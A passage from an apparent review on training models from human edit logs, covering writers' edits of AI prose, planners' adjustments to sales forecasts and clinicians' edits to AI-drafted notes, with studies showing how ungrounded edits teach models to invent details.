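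The theory also doesn't explain why DPO on summaries from strong editors did worse than no training. Part of the reason may be that its models tended to repeat text until they hit the length limit. The researchers trimmed the repetition from every method's output before scoring, but that may not have fully fixed the problem.

The early ensemble trains one model on the sum of the fine-tuning loss and the DPO loss, with an adjustable weight. It was by far the best method for summaries. Combining the two losses also helped in Berger and colleagues' translation results.

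The late ensemble keeps the separately trained models, including the early ensemble. For each new request, it picks the model with the lowest average edit cost so far, after subtracting a bonus that is larger for models it has seldom tried. In the table's averages, the late ensemble is never more than 0.08 behind the best method, while the early ensemble is 0.15 behind in the last column. The two are almost level on Misra and colleagues' worst-case score, at 0.159 and 0.161.

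### A planner who is consistently wrong

These scores all measure editing, so they can't show what happens when the editor is wrong. The shop can illustrate this with a slightly changed version of an example that Misra and colleagues use to show that their assumptions can hold. Suppose that in an ordinary week the planner ends on 110 with probability 0.7 and on 100, 120 or 130 with probability 0.1 each, whatever the draft. The old model writes these four forecasts equally often, and any change has an edit cost of 1, whatever its size.

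The planner changes a draft of 110 in 30% of cases and any other draft in 90%. With β at about 0.31, the optimal model gives 110 a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. The balance equation holds exactly, because the planner is seven times as likely to change 100 to 110 as to change 110 to 100, and the model is seven times as likely to produce 110 as 100. The contraction also holds, with γ at 0.7. But the optimal model reproduces the planner's habit. The shop sells 100, and the model gives that correct forecast the same probability as 130.

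A late ensemble would make the problem worse if it selected between an accurate model and one that predicted 110. The planner would edit the accurate model's forecasts more often, so the ensemble would learn to select the other model.

This is hardly a flaw for the tasks in the experiment, where the user's taste is the standard. But Misra and colleagues also have coding assistants in mind, and a programmer can leave broken code unchanged.

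### How professional writers edit AI prose

Real editors are less uniform than simulated ones. Jeong and colleagues, who worked with doctors' edits, object that Gao and colleagues' simulation wasn't based on how people edit. For prose, the most detailed record of edits is in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024). The researchers hired 18 writers with formal training in creative writing, who made 8,035 edits to 1,057 AI-written paragraphs, most of them fiction. The writers chose one of seven reasons for each edit. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, needless explanation for 18% and clichés for 17%.

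Other writers usually thought the edits improved the text. Twelve of the 18 writers ranked three versions of paragraphs they hadn't seen before, without knowing where each version came from. They ranked the version edited by a writer first 65% of the time and the unedited draft last 60% of the time. An AI-edited version usually came in between. These rankings support the basic assumption of coactive learning better than a simulated editor can. But the judges came from the same group as the editors and had similar training, so other readers might disagree.

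The writers agreed much less about what to change. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, one averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others averaged 6.0 and 6.3. Their agreement on which passages needed work was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.23 when their reasons also had to match. In one paragraph, all three objected to "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One wrote that the numbers stared back, another wrote that they were "barreling over one another", and the third cut the phrase.

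It is hard to say what the single best output would be, or why each writer should be expected to have a fair chance of reaching it. A model trained on the pooled edits would learn a mixture of the writers' tastes, weighted by how much each writer edited. One writer edited 125 paragraphs and another only 23.

Some edits also added content. About 30% of the edits that weren't deletions changed the meaning, according to an automatic measure of similarity. One writer replaced a vague phrase about unsaid words with a statement that a character hadn't told the others her boyfriend was black. The change improves the story, but it is ungrounded, and fine-tuning on many edits like it would teach a model to make up details.

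The writers were also paid to edit texts they had no use for. Chakrabarty and colleagues warn that tiredness and low motivation may have made some edits less careful. Someone like Ana has more at stake but less time, and may let a cliché pass.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu later used these edits to train a reward model, which scores a text for quality (*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, 2025). It learned to rate the edited paragraph above the draft and to predict the writers' quality scores. On new texts, professional writers preferred the higher-scoring version 66% of the time, and 72% when the scores were more than one point apart on a ten-point scale, so the model did learn something from the edits about what writers like. But on LM Arena, a website where ordinary users choose between chatbot answers, its scores matched users' choices only 51% of the time, which is about chance. No other model in the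 study got above 60% on these comparisons, so the users' choices may be noisy or depend on something other than style.

The reward model may also have learned from the edits to recognize human writing, which could explain part of its overall accuracy of 74% across five sets of comparisons. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, scored 65% on the same comparisons without any training on these edits. On one set that pairs human texts with AI texts, Pangram was right every time and the reward model 99.8% of the time. When people had written both texts, the reward model's accuracy dropped to 67%.

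## Sales forecasting, where edits can be checked against sales

Many companies use software to forecast each product's sales from its past sales every week or month. The software often uses exponential smoothing, a running average that gives recent sales more weight. Planners then review the forecasts, usually in a meeting with colleagues from marketing, sales and production. If they think a forecast leaves something out, they may raise or lower it, which is called a judgmental adjustment.

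Actual sales later show whether the model's forecast or the planner's edit was closer. Customers never see the forecast, so unless the shop runs out of stock, they buy the same amount whichever figure the planner chooses. Few other kinds of edit can be checked this cleanly. If Ana edits an email before sending it to Jack, for example, nobody finds out how he would have answered the original draft.

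### Which adjustments help

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies in Britain: a pharmaceutical company, a food manufacturer, a maker of household cleaning products and a national retailer. Planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average at every company except the retailer. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often made forecasts less accurate. Planners were also much more likely to improve a forecast by lowering it than by raising it.

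*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper on the same companies, gives detailed figures. It measures the absolute percentage error, the gap between the forecast and actual sales divided by actual sales. If the forecast is 120 and 100 units sell, the error is 20%. The means in the table leave out the most extreme 2% of values.

| Forecasts | Number | Mean error, software | Mean error, final | Median error, software | Median error, final |
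|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Manufacturers, unchanged | 3,174 | 60.5% | 60.5% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |
| Retailer, unchanged | 50,427 | 19.3% | 19.3% | 13.5% | 13.5% |

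*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) found that planners' adjustments at the manufacturers improved accuracy by 3.6 percentage points overall, with all of the gain coming from lowered forecasts. Lowering a forecast cut the mean error by 20 points. Raising one increased the mean error by more than 10 points, but much of that increase came from a few very bad adjustments, and the median error fell slightly.

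The manufacturers' planners were fairly good at spotting which products would sell more than the software predicted. Where they raised the forecast, the software's median forecast was 9.8% too low. But they raised it too far, and their median forecast was 9.4% too high. In about a third of these cases, sales were below the software's forecast, so any increase was a mistake. Lowering forecasts worked better, and took the median forecast from 14.0% too high to 2.2% too low.

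Planners tend to have better reasons for larger adjustments. In the smaller half of the manufacturers' increases, 55% were in the right direction, little better than chance, compared with 74% in the larger half. Fildes and Goodwin argue that planners need nerve to make a large change, since senior managers may notice if it goes wrong. They suspect that planners make some of the small changes just to show that they are doing their job.

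The forecasts that planners left alone were usually better to begin with. At the manufacturers, the median error was 13.6% for those forecasts and about 20% for the ones they changed. Yet the mean error of the unchanged forecasts was 60.5%, so the planners must also have left some very inaccurate ones alone. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings adjust more of the forecasts that come up early and accept the later ones as they tire. At the retailer, four people handled more than 26,000 forecasts a week and changed only about 8% of them. A training method that counts every unchanged forecast as a success would therefore also reward forecasts that went unchanged only because they came up late in a meeting.

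Percentage errors make upward adjustments look worse than they are. If a planner raises two forecasts from 100 to 150 units, and the first product sells 150 while the second sells 50, the first error falls by 50 units and the second rises by 50, so the total error doesn't change. But the percentage error falls from 33% to 0 for the first product and rises from 100% to 200% for the second.

Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas (2010) avoid this problem in *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts* by measuring errors in units. For each product, they divide the average error of the planners' forecasts by the average error of the software's. At one consumer goods company, upward adjustments changed the mean percentage error only from 26.0% to 26.1%. But they reduced the error in units by about 12%, and downward adjustments reduced it more, by about 20%. So planners do seem to know something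 about coming increases.

Of the retailer's increases, 83% were too large or in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin looked into why and found that many of the retailer's "forecasts" were really decisions about stock. If the software predicted sales of 500, a planner might write 550 so that the shop would run out only if demand was extremely high. That may be a sensible amount to stock, but a model trained on such records as if they were forecasts would learn to predict 10% too much.

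The broadest evidence comes from *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), which pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for just over half of the products, though the results varied between datasets. Increases were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while decreases usually improved them, particularly large ones. So even a model that perfectly reproduced the planners' final figures would typically be no better than the software for nearly half of the products.

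### Why planners change forecasts

The best reason to adjust a forecast is information that the program doesn't have. For example, a program that uses only past sales can't account for a half-price offer that starts on Monday. Planners at most of the four companies named promotions as the main reason for their changes. They also mentioned price changes, the weather and stock levels.

In the pooled data, however, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found only weak evidence that planners made good use of such information. Planners seemed to respond instead to cues that were irrelevant or not very informative. These cues may include the size and timing of the previous promotion. In an earlier experiment by Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal (2015), *Information use in supply chain forecasting*, participants saw a statistical forecast and information about a coming promotion, then adjusted the forecast. The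 previous promotion's size and timing strongly affected their adjustments, although the researchers considered both irrelevant.

Optimism is the usual explanation for the poor record of upward adjustments. Fildes and Goodwin think planners pick up enthusiasm from their colleagues in sales and marketing. But participants in the promotion experiment consistently underestimated the effect of promotions. Perhaps people are optimistic mainly about products they or their colleagues have to sell.

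Office politics can push forecasts up or down. A later case study, *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2021), describes how operations departments may raise forecasts to avoid running out of stock, while others lower them so that sales staff earn rewards for beating them. In an older survey of product managers at a multinational, 92% thought politics influenced their forecasts.

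Some planners change a forecast to feel ownership of it, or because they distrust the software. The case study cites an experiment by Önkal and colleagues in which people saw identical forecasts but made larger changes when they thought an algorithm, rather than a human expert, had produced them. A model trained on such edits could learn to move away from its own forecasts only because people distrust algorithms.

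Planners also see patterns in noise. Sales of most products go up and down at random, and planners can easily invent a reason for each movement afterward. Fildes and Goodwin retell the story of a Nobel laureate who published a theory to explain an oddity in an economic graph, but the oddity turned out to come from an arithmetic error.

The companies' records were little help in separating these motives. Three of the four forecasting programs had a place for notes, but planners used it so unsystematically that they couldn't use the notes to explain their past adjustments.

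### Adjustment as a habit

In *Properties of expert adjustments of model-based SKU-level forecasts*, Franses and Legerstee (2009) studied a pharmaceutical company whose planners changed about 90% of the software's forecasts for individual products (stock keeping units, or SKUs). They found that the adjustments were largely predictable. A planner's own earlier adjustment had about three times as much weight in the prediction as the software's past errors. If planners had responded only to news, their earlier adjustments would have been little help in predicting the next one. The direction of the adjustments also tended to repeat, according to *Dynamics of expert adjustment to model-based forecast* (2007).

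The repeated adjustments at this company don't seem to have been correcting a recurring mistake in the software, which would have justified them. Franses and Legerstee (2010), in *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?*, concluded that the planners' forecasts were at best as good as the software's and more often worse, because the planners gave too much weight to their own contribution.

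Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016), in *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?*, used the same company's data to study how planners react when an adjustment goes badly wrong. They measure each adjustment as a share of the error it should have corrected:

$$\beta = \frac{\text{final forecast} - \text{software forecast}}{\text{actual sales} - \text{software forecast}}$$

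Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 units and actual sales are 120. If a planner raises the forecast to 110, β is 0.5 and the error falls by half. Raising it to 120 gives a β of 1 and removes the error entirely. Raising it to 170 gives a β of 3.5 and increases the error from 20 units to 50. In general, the new error is |1 − β| times the old one, so an adjustment reduces the error whenever β is between 0 and 2.

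Only 49% of the 18,192 adjustments helped. About a quarter were what Petropoulos and colleagues call big losses, where the error more than doubled (β below −1 or above 3).

After a big loss, planners were more likely than usual to make another very large adjustment. They also tended to adjust in the same wrong direction again, for example by raising the next forecast when they had just forecast far too much. The fitted equation implies that they repeated the direction about 70% of the time when the new adjustment was small, and about 76% when it was very large. Forecasts that planners adjusted after a big loss were 14% less accurate than the software's, while those they adjusted at other times were 1.7% more accurate.

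Petropoulos and colleagues found evidence against bad timing as an explanation for repeated losses. A planner who expected sales to jump in May, and saw no jump, might reasonably expect it in June. The software's forecast doesn't account for the event, so its errors should be unusually large when the jump comes. But in the months after two big losses in a row, the software's errors were smaller than average. The researchers think that planners were acting on unreliable information, or misreading it, and kept doing so after it had led to losses. The kind of habit that Franses and Legerstee measured would also produce this pattern.

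Planners' habits matter for training because they are easier to learn than the new information planners act on. A model given only past sales and past edits can learn that a certain planner always adds 10, but not that a customer phoned this morning. It could therefore predict the planners' edits quite accurately without having learned anything useful about sales.

### Correcting adjustments with past sales

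Once a company has enough records with known sales, it can estimate how much of a typical adjustment to believe. Fildes and colleagues (2006) fitted this equation:

$$\text{sales} = a \times \text{software forecast} + b \times \text{adjustment} + \text{error}$$

If the planners' final figures were the best possible forecasts, a and b would both be 1. If the adjustments were worthless, b would be 0. The table applies the estimated values of a and b to a software forecast of 100 that a planner raises or lowers by 40.

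| Adjustment | a | b | Planner's forecast | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 0.987 | 0.450 | 140 | 116.7 |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 0.995 | 0.989 | 60 | 59.9 |
| Retailer, raised | 0.864 | 0.272 | 140 | 97.3 |
| Retailer, lowered | 0.913 | 0.622 | 60 | 66.4 |

The manufacturers' decreases need almost no correction, but less than half of each increase is justified. At the retailer, when a planner raises the software's forecast of 100 by 40, the corrected forecast is slightly below 100. The software tended to forecast too much for these products, and the planner's change contains too little information to make up for that. Four edits of the same size therefore need quite different corrections.

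Fildes and colleagues tested the correction on later months that they hadn't used to fit the equation. For forecasts that manufacturers had raised, it reduced the mean error from 42.5% to 32.9%. The software alone had a mean error of 32.3%, so the corrected forecasts were no better on the mean. Their median error was lower, at 18.9% compared with the software's 21.0%. For forecasts that the retailer had raised, the correction reduced the error from 47.7% to 27.4%, which was better than the software's 30.3%.

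A simpler rule is to average the two forecasts. Blattberg and Hoch proposed this in 1990 as "50% model + 50% manager", for cases where the manager and the model forecast independently. A planner who adjusts a forecast has already seen it, so averaging just halves the adjustment, equivalent to setting a to 1 and b to 0.5. For the manufacturers' increases, where the estimated b was close to 0.5, halving reduced the mean error from 42.5% to 38.1%. For their decreases, which were already about right, halving increased the error from 29.8% to 49.3%.

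Halving planners' changes works well when planners are overreacting. In the pharmaceutical data, Petropoulos and colleagues halved the changes only after big losses. Those forecasts went from 14% less accurate than the software's to 3.5% more accurate, so the planners' changes contained some useful information.

Small adjustments are often wrong, but when Fildes and colleagues removed the smaller half of the manufacturers' adjustments, the mean error rose for both increases and decreases. The small decreases often went in the right direction but not far enough, so removing them lost some accuracy. Filtering an edit log by edit size may therefore remove useful corrections along with the noise.

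The right correction may also vary with the size of the adjustment in a way that a straight line doesn't capture. Davydenko and colleagues fitted a curve instead, using about 80% of the records from a second consumer goods company, and tested it on the rest. Measured in units, the planners' forecasts had about 7% less error than the software's before correction and about 16% less after it. The 2025 pooled study also found that removing bias improved adjusted forecasts.

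All these corrections start from a fresh adjustment, so they still need a planner. Training on an edit log is usually meant to save people that work, but there is weaker evidence that old adjustments can do this. Franses and Legerstee (2013), in *Do statistical forecasting models for SKU-level data benefit from including past expert knowledge?*, added planners' past judgments to statistical models as extra variables. On average, this didn't seem to make up for information missing from the models, though it could help where a model performed poorly. That is plausible, because what a planner learned from a phone call last year doesn't help predict this year's sales, while a planner's repeated corrections to a bad model may show what is wrong with it.

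Fildes and colleagues warn that planners may put in less effort if they know a program will correct their figures, or may exaggerate their changes to compensate. If planners start adding 80 when they mean 40, a correction based on their old behavior will be wrong.

### When a copy does better than the person

Even when a company has no outcomes to check against, it can gain something by training a model to copy its experts. People often judge the same case differently on different days, and a model of their usual judgments can leave out this variation.

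Suppose a planner's figures are 10 units too high on average and vary randomly with a standard deviation of 15. Their mean squared error is then 10² + 15² = 325. A model that predicts the planner's average figure for the circumstances removes the random part of the error but keeps all of the bias, so its mean squared error is 10² = 100.

Researchers call this method judgmental bootstrapping. They fit a model to a person's past decisions, not to the outcomes, then apply it to new cases. Bowman brought the idea to business in 1963, arguing that managers might gain more from being consistent than from using supposedly optimal rules.

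Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, tested models of salespeople's pricing at a company that sells aluminum to other businesses. The salespeople priced each order, taking into account the cost of the metal, the size of the order and what they knew about the client. The researchers modeled each salesperson's pricing separately. For eight working days, they randomly chose which price requests would come with a recommendation from the salesperson's own model. The salesperson could accept the recommendation, change it or ignore it.

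The recommendations raised profit by 11%, or $10.95 for each product in an order. They worked by anchoring the salespeople, who moved their prices closer to the model's. So anchoring can be useful if the draft is better than what the person would have done alone. The researchers assigned the recommendations at random, so the difference in profit is hard to explain another way, but eight days is too short to show whether clients stayed loyal.

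Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer also estimated that expected profit would be 4.9% higher if the models set every price than if the salespeople did. It would be 7.8% higher than with the salespeople's prices if another program assigned each order to either a model or a salesperson. That program tended to assign the more complicated orders to salespeople. A salesperson might learn on the phone that a client needs the metal urgently and will pay more, information that isn't available to the model.

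A model gets this benefit only if it gives the person's typical answer. A fine-tuned language model that samples its answers at random, as chatbots commonly do, keeps the variation in the person's answers. The imitating model that predicted 90 in a quarter of promotion weeks did the same.

### Asking only for the missing information

Planners also find it hard to vary how much they trust a program. The earlier formula for anchoring gives the planner's own figure the same weight, w, every time. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports that people tend to use a constant weight like this, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions, and their constant weighting increased the prediction error by 20 to 61%.

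For example, suppose the program predicts 100 in two different weeks and w is one half. In the first week, the planner knows of an extra order for 40 units, so the planner's own figure is 140 and the final figure is 120, which is 20 too low. In the second week, the planner has no news, only a vague feeling that sales will be 80, and writes 90 when 100 would have been right. Doubling every adjustment would correct the first forecast but lower the second to 80, so no single value of b can correct both.

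The same researchers tried two remedies. Showing people which information the algorithm used reduced their prediction error by 25%, even when they couldn't see how it worked. Encouraging them to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information reduced the error by 34%.

Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, suggest asking people how much the algorithm should change its forecast because of information it doesn't use. They call this amount the private information adjustment. Companies normally ask people for their own forecast instead and feed that into the algorithm.

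If planners are asked only about the extra order, they don't have to redo the algorithm's work. To give a complete forecast, a planner has to weigh past sales, the season and the order. They may get the order exactly right and still write 125 one day and 150 the next, because they read the sales history slightly differently. They would say 40 both times if asked only about the order.

Ibrahim and colleagues prove that the new question produces more accurate predictions when people make random errors. The gain is larger when people erratically use information the algorithm also has, and smaller when they erratically use their private information. Perfectly consistent people would do equally well with either question. Experiments with students and online workers supported these results, though planners who have to defend their numbers in a meeting might answer less honestly.

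A log of such answers would be much easier to interpret than final figures, because it would separate the planner's news from the planner's opinion of the program. But the answers would be ungrounded edits by design, so the company should use them to correct that week's forecast and not to train the program.

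## Clinical notes, where edits add what the model could not know

Doctors who correct AI-written notes often know things the model doesn't, just as a planner adjusting a sales forecast may have heard from a customer. Unlike a forecast, a note has no later result that shows whether it was right, so edits to notes can mislead a developer. Training on a doctor's true addition can teach the model to make things up, because the model had no source for it. A false statement that the doctor overlooked can also pass for a correct one.

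### What clinicians change and why

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts from two medical scribe programs with the versions that 73 clinicians at a Californian health system kept. The study divided the changes in 200 notes from 33 specialties into 713 units of one or more sentences. Details of a test, procedure or order changed in 40% of the units, symptoms in 30%, medication in 27% and diagnoses in 26%. A unit could count under several headings. Only 7% swapped an everyday word for a medical one or the reverse.

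Some of these edits look like corrections. One clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID". Others added detail, such as finger-by-finger measurements in a hand surgeon's note. Guo and colleagues didn't have the recordings, so they couldn't tell whether the surgeon had said the measurements aloud. They also didn't check whether the drafts or the edits were correct.

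The same group then interviewed 30 clinicians about their reasons for editing, in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Seventeen mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record, for example after a program had recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's. But 25 mentioned billing, legal protection or standards of evidence. One neurosurgeon adds the number of weeks of physical therapy because an insurer may ask for it before approving an operation. Another specialist writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling lupus out, in case the diagnosis changes later. The study counted how many clinicians mentioned each reason, so it doesn't show which reason causes the most edits.

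Clinicians edit for different reasons, so even a small edit is hard to interpret. Several clinicians complained that they had said "possibly" and the program had recorded a certainty. A doctor who changes "due to diabetes" to "likely due to diabetes" may be restoring what they said or guarding against a lawsuit. A model trained on many such edits would learn to hedge even when the evidence is clear.

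### How a true addition teaches a model to invent

Suppose a scribe program uses recordings of visits to draft notes for 100 patients with kidney disease. The blood results come back after the patients have gone home. In 60 of the notes, the doctor adds the patient's potassium level, which is 4.8 in 20 notes, 5.1 in 25 and 5.4 in 15. All 60 additions are true and useful.

The next model also gets only the recording, so it has no access to anyone's potassium level. Supervised fine-tuning still pushes it to match the frequencies in the log, by adding a potassium level 60% of the time and choosing each number as often as the doctors wrote it. For a new patient whose level is 5.4, it would write the right number 15% of the time and a wrong one 45% of the time. If it always picked the most likely next word, it would write 5.1 for every patient.

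The imitating model that predicted 90 in random promotion weeks had the same fault. But an invented potassium level is harder to catch than an odd forecast, because it looks like a measurement. A busy doctor could easily assume it came from the patient's records.

Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of the notes in their sample of 30,000 contain at least one ungrounded edit. They looked only at the assessment and plan, the part of a note where the doctor gives a diagnosis and the next steps. A language model flagged 57% of the notes as containing such an edit. One of the researchers reviewed 20 visits by hand and confirmed the result in 80% of them, which gives an estimate of 0.57 × 0.80, or 45.6%. Because the manual check was so small, the true share could plausibly be 33 to 52%, or higher if the language model missed some ungrounded edits.

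Whether an edit is ungrounded depends on what information the program has. Most scribe programs have no direct access to the patient's chart, so a doctor who corrects a misspelled name is adding something the program couldn't have known. If the program had access to the chart, it could reasonably be trained on the same correction. Some clinicians told Guo and colleagues that they give the program information it would otherwise miss, such as by saying aloud where a rash is when a patient points to it.

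### Separating the edits a model can learn from

Jeong and colleagues classify each edit by asking three questions about it.

| Question | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Does the edit change medical content? | Clinical or non-clinical | Changing "antibiotics" to "vancomycin" is clinical. Turning a paragraph into bullet points is not. |
| If so, does the model's input support the change? | Grounded or ungrounded | Adding a drug that an earlier note mentions is grounded. Adding a result that a colleague gave the doctor in the corridor is ungrounded. |
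| Would most clinicians make the same edit? | Global or personal | Correcting a wrong diagnosis is global. Preferring "y.o." to "year old" is personal. |

Clinical edits may correct an error, add something the draft left out, remove something unnecessary, make a statement more specific, or change how certain it sounds.

No hospital has published a log of real edits like these, so the researchers built a partly artificial one from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. They used 5,821 hospital admissions and a part of the discharge summary called the brief hospital course, which describes what happened during the patient's stay. Three small open models, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each drafted it from the patient's earlier notes. (Some admissions had too many notes for a model to read, and the researchers left those out for that model.)

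GPT-5.5 then edited the draft in place of a doctor. It first changed the medical content to match the summary a real doctor had written for the same patient, then changed the style to match. The additions therefore came from real summaries and included facts that were not in the earlier notes. Nurse practitioners who reviewed 25 of the edits considered all of them reasonable.

To filter the log, GPT-5.5 compared each draft with its edited version and the patient's earlier notes, then listed and classified the edits. The program then reversed the unwanted edits by deleting added text, restoring removed text, and changing replaced text back to the original wording. One filter reversed only the ungrounded edits, and a stricter one also reversed the personal edits.

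### Training with and without the ungrounded edits

Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned each model on edited versions of its own drafts. The table gives the results for Qwen. Agreement is the MEDCON score, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the medical terms in the model's summary match those in the doctor's. Support is the share of the model's statements that follow from the earlier notes. Accuracy is a score from 1 to 5 for the whole summary.

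| Training data | Agreement | Support | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.253 | 90.0% | 3.4 |
| All edits | 0.380 | 75.3% | 1.9 |
| 30% of ungrounded edits removed | 0.382 | 78.3% | 2.2 |
| 50% removed | 0.372 | 81.1% | 2.4 |
| 75% removed | 0.376 | 82.8% | 2.7 |
| All ungrounded edits removed | 0.371 | 88.0% | 3.3 |

Training on all the edits made Qwen better at choosing which facts to include, as its higher agreement score shows. Before measuring agreement, the researchers removed from the doctors' summaries every statement that clinicians had judged unsupported by the earlier notes, so models could not raise their scores by guessing those statements. But Qwen also invented more, and its accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94.

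The other two models changed in the same direction. Gemma's agreement rose from 0.229 to 0.359, while its accuracy fell only from 2.32 to 2.14. Llama's agreement rose from 0.290 to 0.363, and its accuracy fell from 2.92 to 1.95.

Removing the ungrounded edits kept over nine tenths of Qwen's gain in agreement and reversed nearly all of the loss in accuracy. Support and accuracy rose with every further batch the researchers removed, so even a filter that misses some ungrounded edits is worth having.

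The percentages make the filtered model look slightly better than it is, because training also made the summaries longer. Qwen's summaries averaged 109 words before training, 280 after training on all edits and 220 after training on the filtered edits. If supported and unsupported statements are about equally long, unsupported text per summary rose from about 11 words to 69 without the filter and 26 with it. The filter prevented most of the increase, but summaries would still contain more than twice as much unsupported text as before training.

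The researchers also fine-tuned the models on the summaries that doctors had written themselves, and all three models again became less faithful to the earlier notes. Any text by someone who knows more than the model can have this effect, not just edits.

Nurse practitioners compared the models' summaries for 10 admissions without knowing which model wrote each one. In 8 of the 10, they judged the original model better grounded than the one trained on all edits. They judged the model trained without ungrounded edits better than the original in 3 cases, about equal in 6 and worse in 1. Ten admissions is a small sample, but the result agrees with the automatic scores.

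### How far the filter can be trusted

GPT-5.5, playing the doctor, edited much more heavily than real doctors seem to. It expanded Qwen's drafts from an average of 107 words to 305. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors in a pilot of a scribe program at the University of California, Davis, typically changed 9% of the words. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of document differ. Still, training on a real log would probably do less damage than the table suggests, because each note would contain less added text.

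The edits may also have been unusually easy to filter, because GPT-5.5 both wrote and classified them. When Claude Opus 4.8 classified and filtered the edits instead, Qwen's accuracy was 2.9, compared with 3.3 with GPT-5.5 and 3.4 for the original model. Filtering still helped a great deal, but only GPT-5.5's filtering recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

GPT-5.5's judgments of whether an edit was grounded matched clinicians' in 75 to 80% of cases. Some of the disputed edits may have been grounded in notes that the MIMIC-III database lacks. Its judgments of whether an edit was personal matched experts' on only 13 of 25 edits (52%), about the rate expected from guessing. The experts were unanimous on only 16 of the 25. The stricter filter therefore removed many edits more or less at random. In the nurse practitioners' comparison, summaries produced using this filter were better grounded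 than the original model's in 5 cases and less well grounded in 4.

None of the three questions is about why the doctor made the edit. For example, most specialists might write "low suspicion for lupus", and the recording might support it, so both filters would keep that edit even if the doctor made it only for legal protection.

Jeong and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning. DPO would probably have a similar problem, because it would treat a note with a potassium level as better than the same note without one.

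### What an unedited draft means

The filter checks only the edits, so if the doctor leaves an invented diagnosis in the draft, it enters the training data. Checking the whole final version against the input would catch more of these errors, but many training methods treat unedited text as approved.

At Davis, 31 doctors used the scribe program for 7,545 notes over two months. Taylor and colleagues had editing figures for 960 of the notes, and the doctors had left 14.9% of those unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across doctors. A doctor who changes few words may be getting excellent drafts or may not be reading them.

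The doctors also rated 356 drafts for errors. They found invented content in 11.5% of them and missing information in 18%. In 5.3%, they found an error that could seriously harm the patient if nobody corrected it. They had agreed to look for errors in these drafts, so they probably noticed more than they would on an ordinary day.

The table shows what happens when reviewers catch only some of the errors in 2,000 drafts, 230 of which contain an invention (11.5%, the same rate as at Davis). It assumes that doctors never correct a statement that was already right, and that a developer counts every draft without a corrected invention as approved.

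| Inventions that doctors catch | Corrected | Left in | Error rate visible in the log | Approved drafts that contain an invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 207 | 23 | 10.4% | 1.3% |
| 60% | 138 | 92 | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| 30% | 69 | 161 | 3.5% | 8.3% |

In the middle row, the developer would reward the model for 92 of its 230 inventions, or 40%, and these would mostly be the hardest to notice. The last column looks reassuring despite this because most drafts contain no inventions. The log also misrepresents progress. If a new model invented just as often but more plausibly, so that doctors caught 30% of its inventions instead of 60%, the visible error rate would fall by half.

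How much reviewers catch depends heavily on the kind of error. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in the sentence, which probably makes its errors easier to spot than made-up statements that read fluently. Missing information is harder to find because there is no incorrect text to notice.

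For AI-drafted replies to patients, the middle row is a closer match. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, physicians sent 35 to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited, so they fixed at most 55 to 65%. They may have fixed fewer, since a physician can rewrite the greeting and still miss the error.

Reviewers may miss even more when they have come to trust a program. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Choosing a rating is simpler than editing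 a text, and few hospitals would keep a program that was wrong so often, but the experiment shows that even experienced reviewers can follow bad advice.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and finds that clinicians in live pilots made little use of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. Doctors may therefore approve fewer whole drafts by accident than the simulation suggests, but a developer still can't assume that they checked every sentence they kept.

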